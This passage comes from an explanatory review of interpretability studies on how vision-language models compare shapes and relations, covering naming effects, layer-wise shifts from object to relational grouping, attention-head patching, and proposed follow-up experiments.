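A language model can also compare two objects by naming them. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B matched familiar shapes such as stars 99.7 per cent of the time but squiggles only 57.1 per cent. Asking it to reason in writing lowered the score on squiggles to 37.7 per cent, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions. Inside the language model, the tokens of a star came to resemble the word "star", while those of a squiggle did not clearly resemble any word.

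Teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles improved matching. Training them directly on the matching task improved it more, and the models trained this way relied less on names. Based on examples of failures, *BabyVision* (2026) likewise attributes models' errors with fine curves and boundaries to compressing shapes into words.

Zhang disputes part of this explanation. In that study, Qwen3-VL-8B was also more accurate with nameable shapes (63 per cent) than with unnameable ones (41 per cent). But the gap in accuracy between the probe at the answer position and the model's own answers differed by only 1.8 points between the two kinds of shape. Names seem to make the shapes easier to compare but not to improve the model's use of the result in its answer.

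All these internal studies use open models, so the failures may not occur in the strongest current systems. Several of those systems chose the relational match every time in the test by Minegishi and colleagues.

### How far this resembles the two stages

Minegishi and colleagues liken their results to the perceptual and relational stages. For each layer of the language model, they measured whether its representations of the four images grouped them by shared objects or by shared pattern. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the grouping was mainly by objects in early layers and mainly by pattern in later ones. The switch came about 45 per cent of the way through the 4B model and about 30 per cent of the way through the 9B. The smallest model, which performed at chance on the task, showed no such switch.

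Each of the two measures correlates the six similarities between the four images with a template of two ones and four zeros. The ones are in different positions in the two templates, so the templates correlate at $-0.5$ with each other and a rise in one score tends to lower the other. Patching gives independent support. In Gemma-4-26B, the head that most favoured the object match was in layer 12, and the head that most favoured the relational match was in layer 28.

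However, "object" means something different in these language models, whose early layers group whole images by what their objects look like, while the early layers of fine-tuned CLIP attend within single objects. The position IDs are closer to CLIP's early stage, because they mark individual objects before the model uses them. But the later steps in the description task retrieve a colour and shape, and don't judge whether two objects match.

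Much of the relational processing also happens in the language model, sometimes through written reasoning. When Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B, its direct answers fell to chance, but it still chose the relational match every time when it reasoned in writing. The CLIP networks that Lepori and colleagues studied cannot compensate in this way because they do not produce written reasoning.

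The comparison takes place in the language model partly because Zhang and Minegishi and colleagues put the objects in separate images, so the encoder could not compare them. If both objects were in one image, the encoder could do part of the comparison, as fine-tuned CLIP does. None of these studies examined a model's internals in that case. LLaVA-1.5 would be a convenient first model to test because its encoder is a CLIP model. Researchers could train a probe for "same" and "different" on the encoder's output, then edit that output and check whether the language model's answer changes.
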